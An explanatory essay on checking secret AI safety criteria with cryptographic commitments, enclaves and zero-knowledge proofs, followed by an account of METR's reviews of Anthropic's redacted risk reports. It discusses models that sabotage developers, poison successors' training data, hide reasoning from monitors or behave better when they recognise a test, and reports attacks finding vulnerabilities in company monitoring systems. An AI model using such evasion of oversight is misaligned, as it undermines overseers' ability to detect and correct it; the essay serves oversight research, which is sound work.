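# Checking whether secret AI safety criteria are followed, using cryptographic commitments, secure enclaves and delayed disclosure

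## Why AI safety criteria are kept secret and what outsiders can check

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The rules that turn results into decisions are called safety criteria. Some criteria are public, but others are secret, meaning that whoever judges the model withholds some or all of the rules, thresholds, tests or scoring methods from the public. Regulators, customers and independent researchers must then decide how far to trust rules they cannot read. Several methods can partly solve this problem. Cryptography lets a developer prove that it wrote a rule down before a certain date, some computer chips can run a test without exposing its contents, and a deadline for publication lets outsiders check the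 rest later. Courts, bank supervisors and software security teams dealt with similar problems long before AI developers did.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, keeps one of its criteria for weapons risk secret. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a model reaches the first level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". A lower alert threshold warns that a model may reach that level before the next assessment. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives no number for the CBRN alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached it, but the later Gemini 3 Pro had not, although it did better on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, and about as well on a test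 of virology troubleshooting. Between the two assessments, the company had revised its framework, which it now considered better calibrated to real-world harm. An outsider cannot tell how much of the change in result came from the model and how much from the threshold. The decision may well be right, since expert testers got little out of Gemini 3 Pro that the web did not already offer.

### Reasons for secrecy

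The most obvious reason to keep a safety criterion secret is that publishing it could help an attacker. A list of the laboratory tasks at which a model succeeds shows what the model can help with, and the test questions may themselves contain hazardous details. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry body, limits public disclosure to information that carries minimal hazard, such as the research question and the general scientific domain. How widely a test should be disclosed can also depend on its result. Presumably, describing a test is sometimes safe if the model failed it but not if the model passed. In that case, a developer's silence about a result hints that the model passed.

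Commercial confidentiality and the fear of gaming are often given together as reasons for secrecy. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes both in credit scoring, where lenders often have no duty to disclose their algorithms. The usual defence is that consumers would game a published formula and competitors would copy it. Both arguments also apply to AI, and there is experimental evidence for the one about gaming. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest developer who knows the audit questions beforehand. They forged training data with those questions in mind and trained a model on it in the ordinary way. The model scored over 99% on the audit but under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution.

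That result justifies hiding test questions from whoever trains the model, but it is a much weaker reason for a company to hide its own threshold from the public, because the company is the one being judged and already knows the threshold. Hiding the threshold even makes one kind of gaming easier, since the company can change it without anyone noticing.

Hazard and confidentiality don't obviously explain everything that developers leave out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and finds in each some useful details that the other two lack. If one company has published a kind of detail without trouble, another needs a specific reason to withhold it. A developer can also publish a test's threshold for notable capability while keeping the questions private.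 Anthropic published such thresholds in the September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The threshold was 0.80 on two long virology tasks, where the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a multiple-choice virology test, the threshold was 0.221, the average score of human experts, and the model scored 0.58.

### Fixed, followed, adequate

Three questions apply to any secret criterion: whether the developer settled it before seeing the results, whether the developer applied it as written, and whether it was adequate.

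Whether a criterion was fixed in advance, whether it was followed and whether it is adequate are separate questions. Suppose a developer decides in January that a model needs stronger safeguards only if it answers 95% of a set of virology questions correctly. In June it applies the rule as written and releases a model that scores 80%. If a model that scores 60% can already help a novice through the hard steps, the criterion was fixed in advance and followed, but inadequate. Another developer might look at the scores first, then choose a sensible threshold and apply it honestly. Its criterion is adequate and followed but was not fixed in advance, so the developer could choose a weaker one next time if a sensible threshold would be inconvenient. A third developer might fix an adequate criterion in advance but fail to apply it because the launch is behind schedule.

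Fixing a criterion requires recording more than a number. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI systems that do research, has the auditor register, before the run starts, the task, the model, the tools and budgets, the baseline for comparison, the rules for stopping and for selecting a result, and the statistical analysis. If any of these is left open, someone can choose it after seeing the score. Loosely worded published rules have the same weakness. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, counts sentences with "may", "could" and "consider" as commitments, as well as those with "will" and "must". The study's own coding rules also needed revision, and the first pass used a version without some later clarifications. Most criteria will need similar revisions, so a check on whether a rule was fixed has to allow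 them and make them visible.

Whether a developer followed its rule can depend on which version of a model it tested. Google DeepMind ran its full set of CBRN tests on what it called a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and only limited further tests on the final one. It judged that the two versions did not differ materially, but outsiders cannot check that judgment.

Adequacy is the hardest of the three for outsiders to judge. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines this question across the industry, and developers have doubts too. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that evade gene synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic is increasingly concerned that the results don't meaningfully indicate whether the designs would work biologically, and it plans to drop the test from future system cards.

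Outside reviewers can find such weaknesses when they have enough to read. The *Review of the CB risk determination*, a September 2026 assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, examined whether the model could replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a novel weapon. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that it probably could not, but objected that the finding relied on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts. They also estimated that human participants in one biological design task had two to ten times the model's resources. They wanted an independent assessor to see all the non-public data, an arrangement that is also relevant to Anthropic's redacted risk reports. All of these objections depend on knowing what the tests were, so a cryptographic check could not have produced them.

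### Structured transparency

Trask and colleagues describe problems of this kind in terms of structured transparency, which means arranging an information flow so that a chosen party learns the answer to a chosen question and nothing more. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can signal whether a bag contains a bomb without revealing its other contents.

Four problems make it difficult to let outsiders check secret criteria without revealing them. The copying problem is that whoever receives information can usually do as they like with it, so a company that gives its biology questions to a regulator cannot take them back. The bundling problem is that a single fact is rarely believable alone. A driver's licence shows a barman the holder's address as well as their age, because nobody would trust a birth date cut out of the card. Similarly, a developer that wants to show its model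 fell below a threshold would ordinarily have to reveal the threshold, the questions and the answers. A trusted third party can look at everything and report only the conclusion, but then somebody has to watch the third party, which is the recursive oversight problem. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins et al., 2023) added the edit problem, which is that a recipient cannot tell whether the holder altered the information before passing it on. This may be the most serious of the four for secret criteria, because a threshold is short and easy to change.

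Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts, which they illustrate with a letter. For the CBRN alert threshold, the aim might be to let the public learn whether Gemini 3 Pro scored below a threshold set before the test, without revealing anything about the threshold's value, the questions or the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model).

Input privacy is the ability to process information without seeing it, as a postal service carries a sealed envelope. With it, an outside tester could ask the model questions without Google DeepMind reading them, and the tester could not copy the weights.

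Output privacy means that the recipient cannot work out the inputs from the result. A letter writer, for example, achieves it by leaving sensitive matters out of the text. A single answer of "below the threshold" reveals little about a secret threshold, but repeated answers can reveal its value. If the threshold is a whole percentage from 0 to 100, seven yes-or-no answers about well-chosen scores are enough to find it, since 2⁷ is 128 and there are only 101 possibilities. A developer that publishes its models' scores on the same test, and reports each time whether the model reached the threshold, lets outsiders narrow the range of possible thresholds with successive releases.

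Input verification, like the signature on the letter, would show that the scoring used the final version of Gemini 3 Pro, the agreed questions and the original threshold. Output verification, like the wax seal, would show that the scoring ran as agreed. Output verification is limited in this example because Google DeepMind decides whether it can rule out severe harm by a "holistic, expert-led decision", which draws on multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and attempts by experts to extract dangerous help. An outsider with the right tools can recompute a score, but nobody can recompute a panel's judgement, though the panel can sign and date it.

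Flow governance determines who may change the arrangement. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued*, a tutorial from a community that promotes privacy software, distinguishes control by one party, control by consensus in which each party has a veto, and schemes in which a set share of the parties must agree. Google DeepMind alone controls its framework. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 revision, identifies several improvements but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. If an outside body had held a veto over the alert threshold, Google DeepMind would have had to submit the September 2025 revision to it. A veto would also slow corrections when the science changes.

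The framework covers only the means of controlling information flows. Trask and colleagues warn that a perfectly enforced flow can still serve bad ends, and they ask for whom an "ideal" flow is ideal. An arrangement with all five parts could accurately report whether a safety threshold was met even if the threshold itself was worthless.

### Committing to a hidden text

The simplest tool for showing that a criterion was fixed is a commitment, a short published value that ties its author to a hidden text without revealing it. The usual ingredient is a hash function, which turns any digital text into a number of fixed length. As OpenMined explains, the same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. The procedure runs as follows:

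1. The developer writes its criterion as a text m and draws a salt r, a long random number.
2. It computes c = H(m, r), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and publishes c. This value is the commitment.
3. After the test it publishes m and r. This step is the opening.
4. Anyone can now compute H(m, r) and compare the answer with c. If they match, m is the text behind the commitment.

Luck and colleagues state that a commitment must be hiding, meaning that c leaks nothing about m, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same c to two different texts.

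The salt prevents outsiders from finding the hashed text by guessing. Suppose the developer hashes "threshold = 25%" without a salt. An outsider who guesses the wording can hash "threshold = 0%", "threshold = 1%" and so on up to 100%, and see which result equals c. This takes at most 101 guesses, which a laptop can check in far less than a second. A threshold with one decimal place raises the maximum to only 1,001. *TRUST* (2026) describes a design in which several auditors vote "pass" or "fail" on the reasoning of an AI system. Two guesses would be enough to expose a vote, so each auditor hashes the vote together with a random salt.

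A 256-bit salt stops the guessing, because each candidate threshold could be paired with any of 2²⁵⁶ salts, or about 10⁷⁷. A machine trying a billion billion salts per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all for one candidate.

Binding also relies on a search too large for anyone to carry out. For any given wrong threshold, there is roughly a 63% chance that some 256-bit salt would produce the same 256-bit hash c, but nobody can find that salt. Even a developer who could choose both texts beforehand would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find two with the same hash. The salt should have a fixed length so that it is clear where the text ends and the salt begins. If the developer joins them end to end and the salt can be any length, a string that begins "threshold = 25" could be opened as a threshold of 25, or as a threshold of 2 with a salt that begins with 5.

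*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) uses both properties to counter an AI system that behaves better when it recognises a test. Let p be the system's true failure rate, d the chance that it recognises a test case, and ε the share of failures it avoids when it does. Auditors who use separate test cases will then measure a failure rate of p(1 − dε). With a true rate of 10%, d = 0.8 and ε = 0.9, they measure 2.8%. In the sealed version, the auditor randomly picks which of the coming real cases to examine, publishes a commitment to that list before the first case arrives, and opens the commitment along with the audit record. The commitment is hiding, so the system cannot tell which cases were chosen and behave better on them, and it is binding, so the auditor cannot swap cases after seeing how they turned out. The expected measured failure rate is then the true 10%.

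### What a commitment leaves open

A cryptographic commitment does not force the developer to open it. If the score is awkward, the developer can stay silent or claim to have lost the salt, and outsiders can learn nothing from c. *TRUST* requires auditors to reveal their votes within a set period. For a safety criterion, a contract or law should similarly set a date for opening the commitment and a consequence for failing to do so, and preferably require an escrow agent to hold a copy of m and r.

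A commitment also doesn't show that the hidden text is precise. A vague criterion such as "We will act if the risk seems significant" can be hashed as easily as a formula. Even "threshold = 25%" is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify how to handle sampling error. Suppose a model answers 26 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 35%. The model needs stronger safeguards if the rule uses the score itself, but not if the rule requires the lower end of the interval to exceed 25%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* avoids this ambiguity by including the statistical test in the criterion. An AI research agent passes the protocol's first gate only if LCB[μ(A*) − μ(b)] ≥ δ_min, meaning that the lower confidence bound on its improvement over the baseline is at least the smallest gain that the auditor has registered as useful.

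A developer that posts c only on its own website can replace the page later, so a third party has to confirm the date. A timestamping authority can sign a statement that it received a particular hash at a particular time, without seeing the text. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for scoring grant applications with a hidden rubric that attaches such a timestamp to the record of each evaluation.

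An independent timestamp proves that c existed by a certain day, but the developer may already have known the score by then. A company could test its model privately in March, choose a threshold in April that it knows the model meets, have the commitment timestamped in May and announce the official test in June. To rule this out, part of the test has to be unavailable to the company until after the commitment, for instance questions that an outside body writes or draws at random in June. Fresh questions would also defeat the use of forged training data described by Luck and colleagues, who propose test data independent of both the model and its training data.

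The easiest attack is to commit to many versions of the criterion. A developer could prepare 101 commitments, one for each whole-number threshold from 0% to 100%, each with its own salt and a genuine timestamp. If the model then scores 31%, the developer can open the commitment to "threshold = 35%", announce that the model stayed below it, and never mention the other hundred. The hash and date would be correct even though the developer chose the threshold after seeing the score.

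The defence is a transparency log, a public record that anyone can inspect and that its operator can add to but not alter unnoticed. In a simple version, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every entry after it, and observers who kept the latest value will see the mismatch. The log helps only if every commitment carries the developer's name and a label for the model and the test, and if commitments made outside the log are rejected. Then 101 entries for one test will stand out even though nobody can read them. A developer might still spread its entries over different labels, so someone has to check how the labels are used.

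Abandoned audits also need to be recorded. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing one audit by luck, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of twenty independent audits. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* therefore counts every audit started, including incomplete ones, against an error budget set in advance.

### Enclaves, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment shows that a text existed. Checking that a developer applied it, before or without any opening, takes other tools.

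A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that runs code on data the machine's owner cannot read. A test author could load secret questions into it, a developer could load a secret model, and only the agreed result would come out. Neither side has to trust the other with its secrets, but both have to trust the chip's maker and the code inside the enclave.

Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which code and data an enclave ran. An outsider compares the hashes in the statement with those of the code and data that the parties agreed on. If the enclave also checks the threshold and its salt against the published commitment c, the outsider learns that the test used the threshold the developer had committed to, without learning the threshold itself.

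A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data, and it needs no special chip. Luck and colleagues list the properties that auditors usually require of one: an honest prover with a true statement always convinces the verifier, a prover who convinces the verifier must hold the hidden data that makes the statement true, and the exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true. A developer might prove, for example, that it knows a threshold and a salt that hash to c, and that the model it has also committed to scores below that threshold on a given set of questions. The proof guarantees only that statement. A developer could give a valid proof of the audit accuracy of the model that scored 99% on its audit and 30% on fresh data, because the statement about the audit questions is true.

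## Anthropic's redacted risk reports and the outsiders who read the full text

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the danger from its own models is low. It removes some passages before publication, so readers can't see the whole argument. To make up for this, Anthropic has shown fuller versions to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR publishes its own opinion of the argument and can tell readers whether the missing passages matter. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

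The arrangement involves no cryptography. METR is a trusted third party, so the recursive oversight problem applies, and the public has to decide how far to believe METR. Much depends on what Anthropic shares and who may cut the reviewer's text. Both changed considerably over the five reviews.

### The 2025 pilot

The first report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic judged this risk to be very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic (2025) said it cut text from the public version if the text would directly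 increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in detail how METR read the unredacted report. On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft report, with the proposed redactions and the replacement text. The team also received an internal critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had earlier used to rule out that Opus 4 had passed a higher threshold for autonomy. Because METR had both versions of the report, it could check whether any redactions were unmarked, which ordinary readers cannot do. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred.

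Anthropic asked METR to assess the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions relatively small and, on balance, justified. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and how far its internal research had progressed.

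Only one group of redactions was material to METR's assessment. It covered how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, and from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. METR recommended replacing the redacted text with a summary, and readers of the final public version learned that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. METR could not directly verify that estimate, so it had to rely on Anthropic on the point where the public most needed an outside check.

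METR tried to verify what Anthropic told it. It listed the assumptions its assessment depended on, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability, and asked Anthropic to confirm or explain each one. It also asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the answers, and got permission to interview staff who had not yet seen them. A false answer would then go undetected only if the people interviewed shared the mistake or joined in the deception. METR managed only one interview before it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

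One of the reviewers' follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read that text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to misbehave without writing the reasoning down. Anthropic at first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Outsiders with only the public text could not have raised the question, because that text never included Anthropic's first answer.

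METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the report's tests would not detect. It also thought Anthropic had understated how much the model's ability to recognise a test might distort the results.

Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. The two sides informally understood that this was to catch leaks of confidential information, not to approve conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing in the text. But the process let Anthropic fix problems in its own report before anyone outside METR saw an assessment of it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of the later issues were new, so the difference is not an exact count of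 repairs. The fixes improved the report, but they also made it harder for the public to judge how well Anthropic argues without help.

### Two reviews in the spring of 2026

METR dealt with that side effect in its next two reviews. Each time, it published one opinion on the report as METR first received it and another on a revised version, and recommended that readers use the first opinion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted report, including five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, and again assessed the cuts on four criteria. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it was less satisfied with the reasoning. It thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.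 The model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, which suggested that there might be more. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

The May review was harsher. METR examined one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. Much of the evidence came from a survey of staff about their use of the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated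 answers to such questions.

The survey covered 16 people. If they were a random sample of the staff and all 16 had answered "no" when asked whether the model could do some job, the true share of staff who would say "yes" could still be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence. With 15 answers, the figure is about 18%. The miscounted answer therefore made little difference to this estimate, though it is the sort of error outside readers are meant to find. The sample size mattered far more, and so did the question of whether staff opinions can measure this risk at all.

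According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask for comments on any specific redactions in the February section, but its argument relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey, which the public could know only from a summary. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. This is a gap in the arrangement, because an omission, unlike a redaction, leaves no mark for anyone to question. A company that wanted to avoid awkward redaction statements could write shorter reports.

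METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. In both spring reviews, part of METR's confidence came from what happened after release. This later evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, but it cannot show that the company had good enough grounds when it made the decision.

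In another criticism that soon became important, METR said in May that Anthropic had considered the danger of fully automated AI research but overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating it.

### The August 2026 report and its first review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much larger. Its section on misalignment alone makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

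The first review of the report appeared on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

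Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

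In this case, the full text made the company look worse than the public text did. Anyone who read only the public text and assumed the redactions were neutral technical detail, as they mostly were in the pilot, would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. METR also had some independent reason for doubt. It reports that in March one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had discovered several new vulnerabilities.

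### The factor of 2

The August report also took up the possibility that METR had raised in May. Anthropic listed an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to its scaling policy, its public rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to an August summary by Benzinga (2026), a financial news service, Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed, which was the figure in dispute. Anthropic had become less confident that the speedup was below that figure because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that the models scored too well for the tests to register improvement.

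*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, compares the public and private descriptions of the speed-up. In the public text, Anthropic described it as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private text, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR also calculated that the private figures for one leading indicator corresponded to a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

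The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the uncertainty. Suppose the true speed-up is normally distributed around 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance that it exceeds 2 is then about 44%. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, and if the distribution is centred on 1.8 instead, the chance falls to about 16%. Someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably guess a lower chance than either, and would not guess that the company itself thought it plausible that the speed-up had passed 2.

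In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, but they make the rounding harder to defend. A false warning leads to some extra caution, whereas a missed one uses up the time the warning was meant to provide, so an estimate of 1.97 with wide uncertainty is a reason to treat the threshold as crossed.

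The threshold of 2 was public, but like the earlier "threshold = 25%", it leaves open whether the central estimate, the upper end of the range or a single leading indicator has to exceed it. The rule also has to specify what the speed-up is measured against, and METR's second publication of November 5 shows how much that can matter.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much closer access than the first four reviews. The fifth review, on automated research, appeared the same day and drew on the same access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report, says that the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees spent August 12 to October 29 on the work, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training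 compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Brinsa, the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive the unreleased models themselves.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the pace of an earlier period, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

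The public part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well.

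When METR included models from all developers, it got a ratio of 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period before late 2025 would also inflate Anthropic's ratio. For example, if Anthropic's normal rate of progress had been a third higher than the rate METR measured for the earlier period, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.4.

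Private data helped with one of these doubts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that released models alone could support a case for a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, with no lasting change in the trend. He argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Brinsa says more cautiously that they make a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. Either way, outsiders who knew only the released models would have had a weaker basis for judging whether progress had sped up.

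METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This share matters for the factor of 2 because Anthropic's public statement in August compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR's main estimate compares the present with the past. On METR's central figures, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without the added help from AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI has sped up research by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. If the pace has tripled, the same share gives 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1. Both factors are probably underestimates, since researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. A company could therefore be improving its models twice as fast as before and still truthfully report that AI had not doubled its speed.

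Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further than METR's official verdict. She read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's review concerned the models of mid-July, and she was writing in November, after several more months of progress.

### The missing evidence

METR opened its assessment by stating that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, the factors that might stop progress from speeding up further. That analysis matters because a doubled pace of research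 may be temporary if computing power or ideas are about to run short, but may double again if they aren't.

METR's partial remedy was a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR states that the table, together with descriptions elsewhere in the text, covers every redaction that was important to its conclusions. A reader can see from the table where the argument depends on redacted evidence and roughly what kind of evidence it is, but not how strong it is. METR also admits that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

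The redacted evidence was also ambiguous, which makes a trusted reader less useful. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. In the pilot, the public relied on METR largely for plain facts, such as whether Anthropic had marked its redactions, but in November it relied on METR's interpretation of data that another competent team might have read differently. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

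In the pilot, METR found Anthropic's redactions reasonable. Brinsa observes that in November METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

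Those two reasons are difficult to separate. A recipe for faster AI research is a hazard if the industry should slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had argued in September. It is also a valuable trade secret, and Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month. The redactions may well be right on both grounds. But only someone who has read the passages can judge whether the safety argument alone would justify redacting them, and in November the public had no such judgement from METR.

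### Who may cut what

Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it, including opinions. For the November review, METR writes, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. Brinsa adds that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. Although the October terms gave Anthropic much more control, it cut nothing from that review and a great deal from the November one.

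The most likely explanation is that METR had more to reveal in November. Its October review gave opinions on a report, while the November assessment used unreleased benchmark scores and training data. Better access makes a reviewer's opinion more reliable, but it also means the text contains more that the company wants to remove. Even so, a veto can affect a review without being used, because the reviewers know about it while they write. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future because their engagement had begun before Anthropic announced a new policy on independent evaluators.

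For comparison, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. This statement and the November one show that the right to comment on redactions is useful, because the two documents would have looked much alike to an outsider if METR could only have written "this text contains redactions".

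OpenAI has also let outsiders in. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities. They published the results in October. Since November 2026, OpenAI has had evaluators embedded in the company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, accepted a rule that its findings from conversations with staff must be confirmed either formally by the company or independently.

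Apollo's rule protects OpenAI from rumours and Apollo from mistakes, but it also affects evidence that only an insider can offer. Some of METR's most interesting material at Anthropic came from conversations. One researcher said that colleagues had once passed over some experiments because coding a single idea could take a day or two, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another named hiring as probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, which does not fit well with METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of it. Under a rule like Apollo's, an evaluator would need either independent support for such a remark, such as a document, or the company's agreement. That standard is sensible for factual claims but poorly suited to an employee's doubts about the official account, because those are the remarks the company has the least reason to agree to.

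Staff statements need careful handling. Brinsa reports that in informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, employees estimated their personal speed-up from the company's strongest internal model at about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's progress had accelerated by a factor of about 2.

### Relying on METR

The best argument for a trusted reader is that it can judge whether a criterion and the evidence for it are good. METR found a miscounted survey answer, a mistaken assurance about training and a route to danger that Anthropic had overlooked. The people who found these problems understood the subject and could ask follow-up questions. METR also seems willing to report findings it did not expect. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, so it probably did not reach its November estimate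 by trying to confirm a prior belief.

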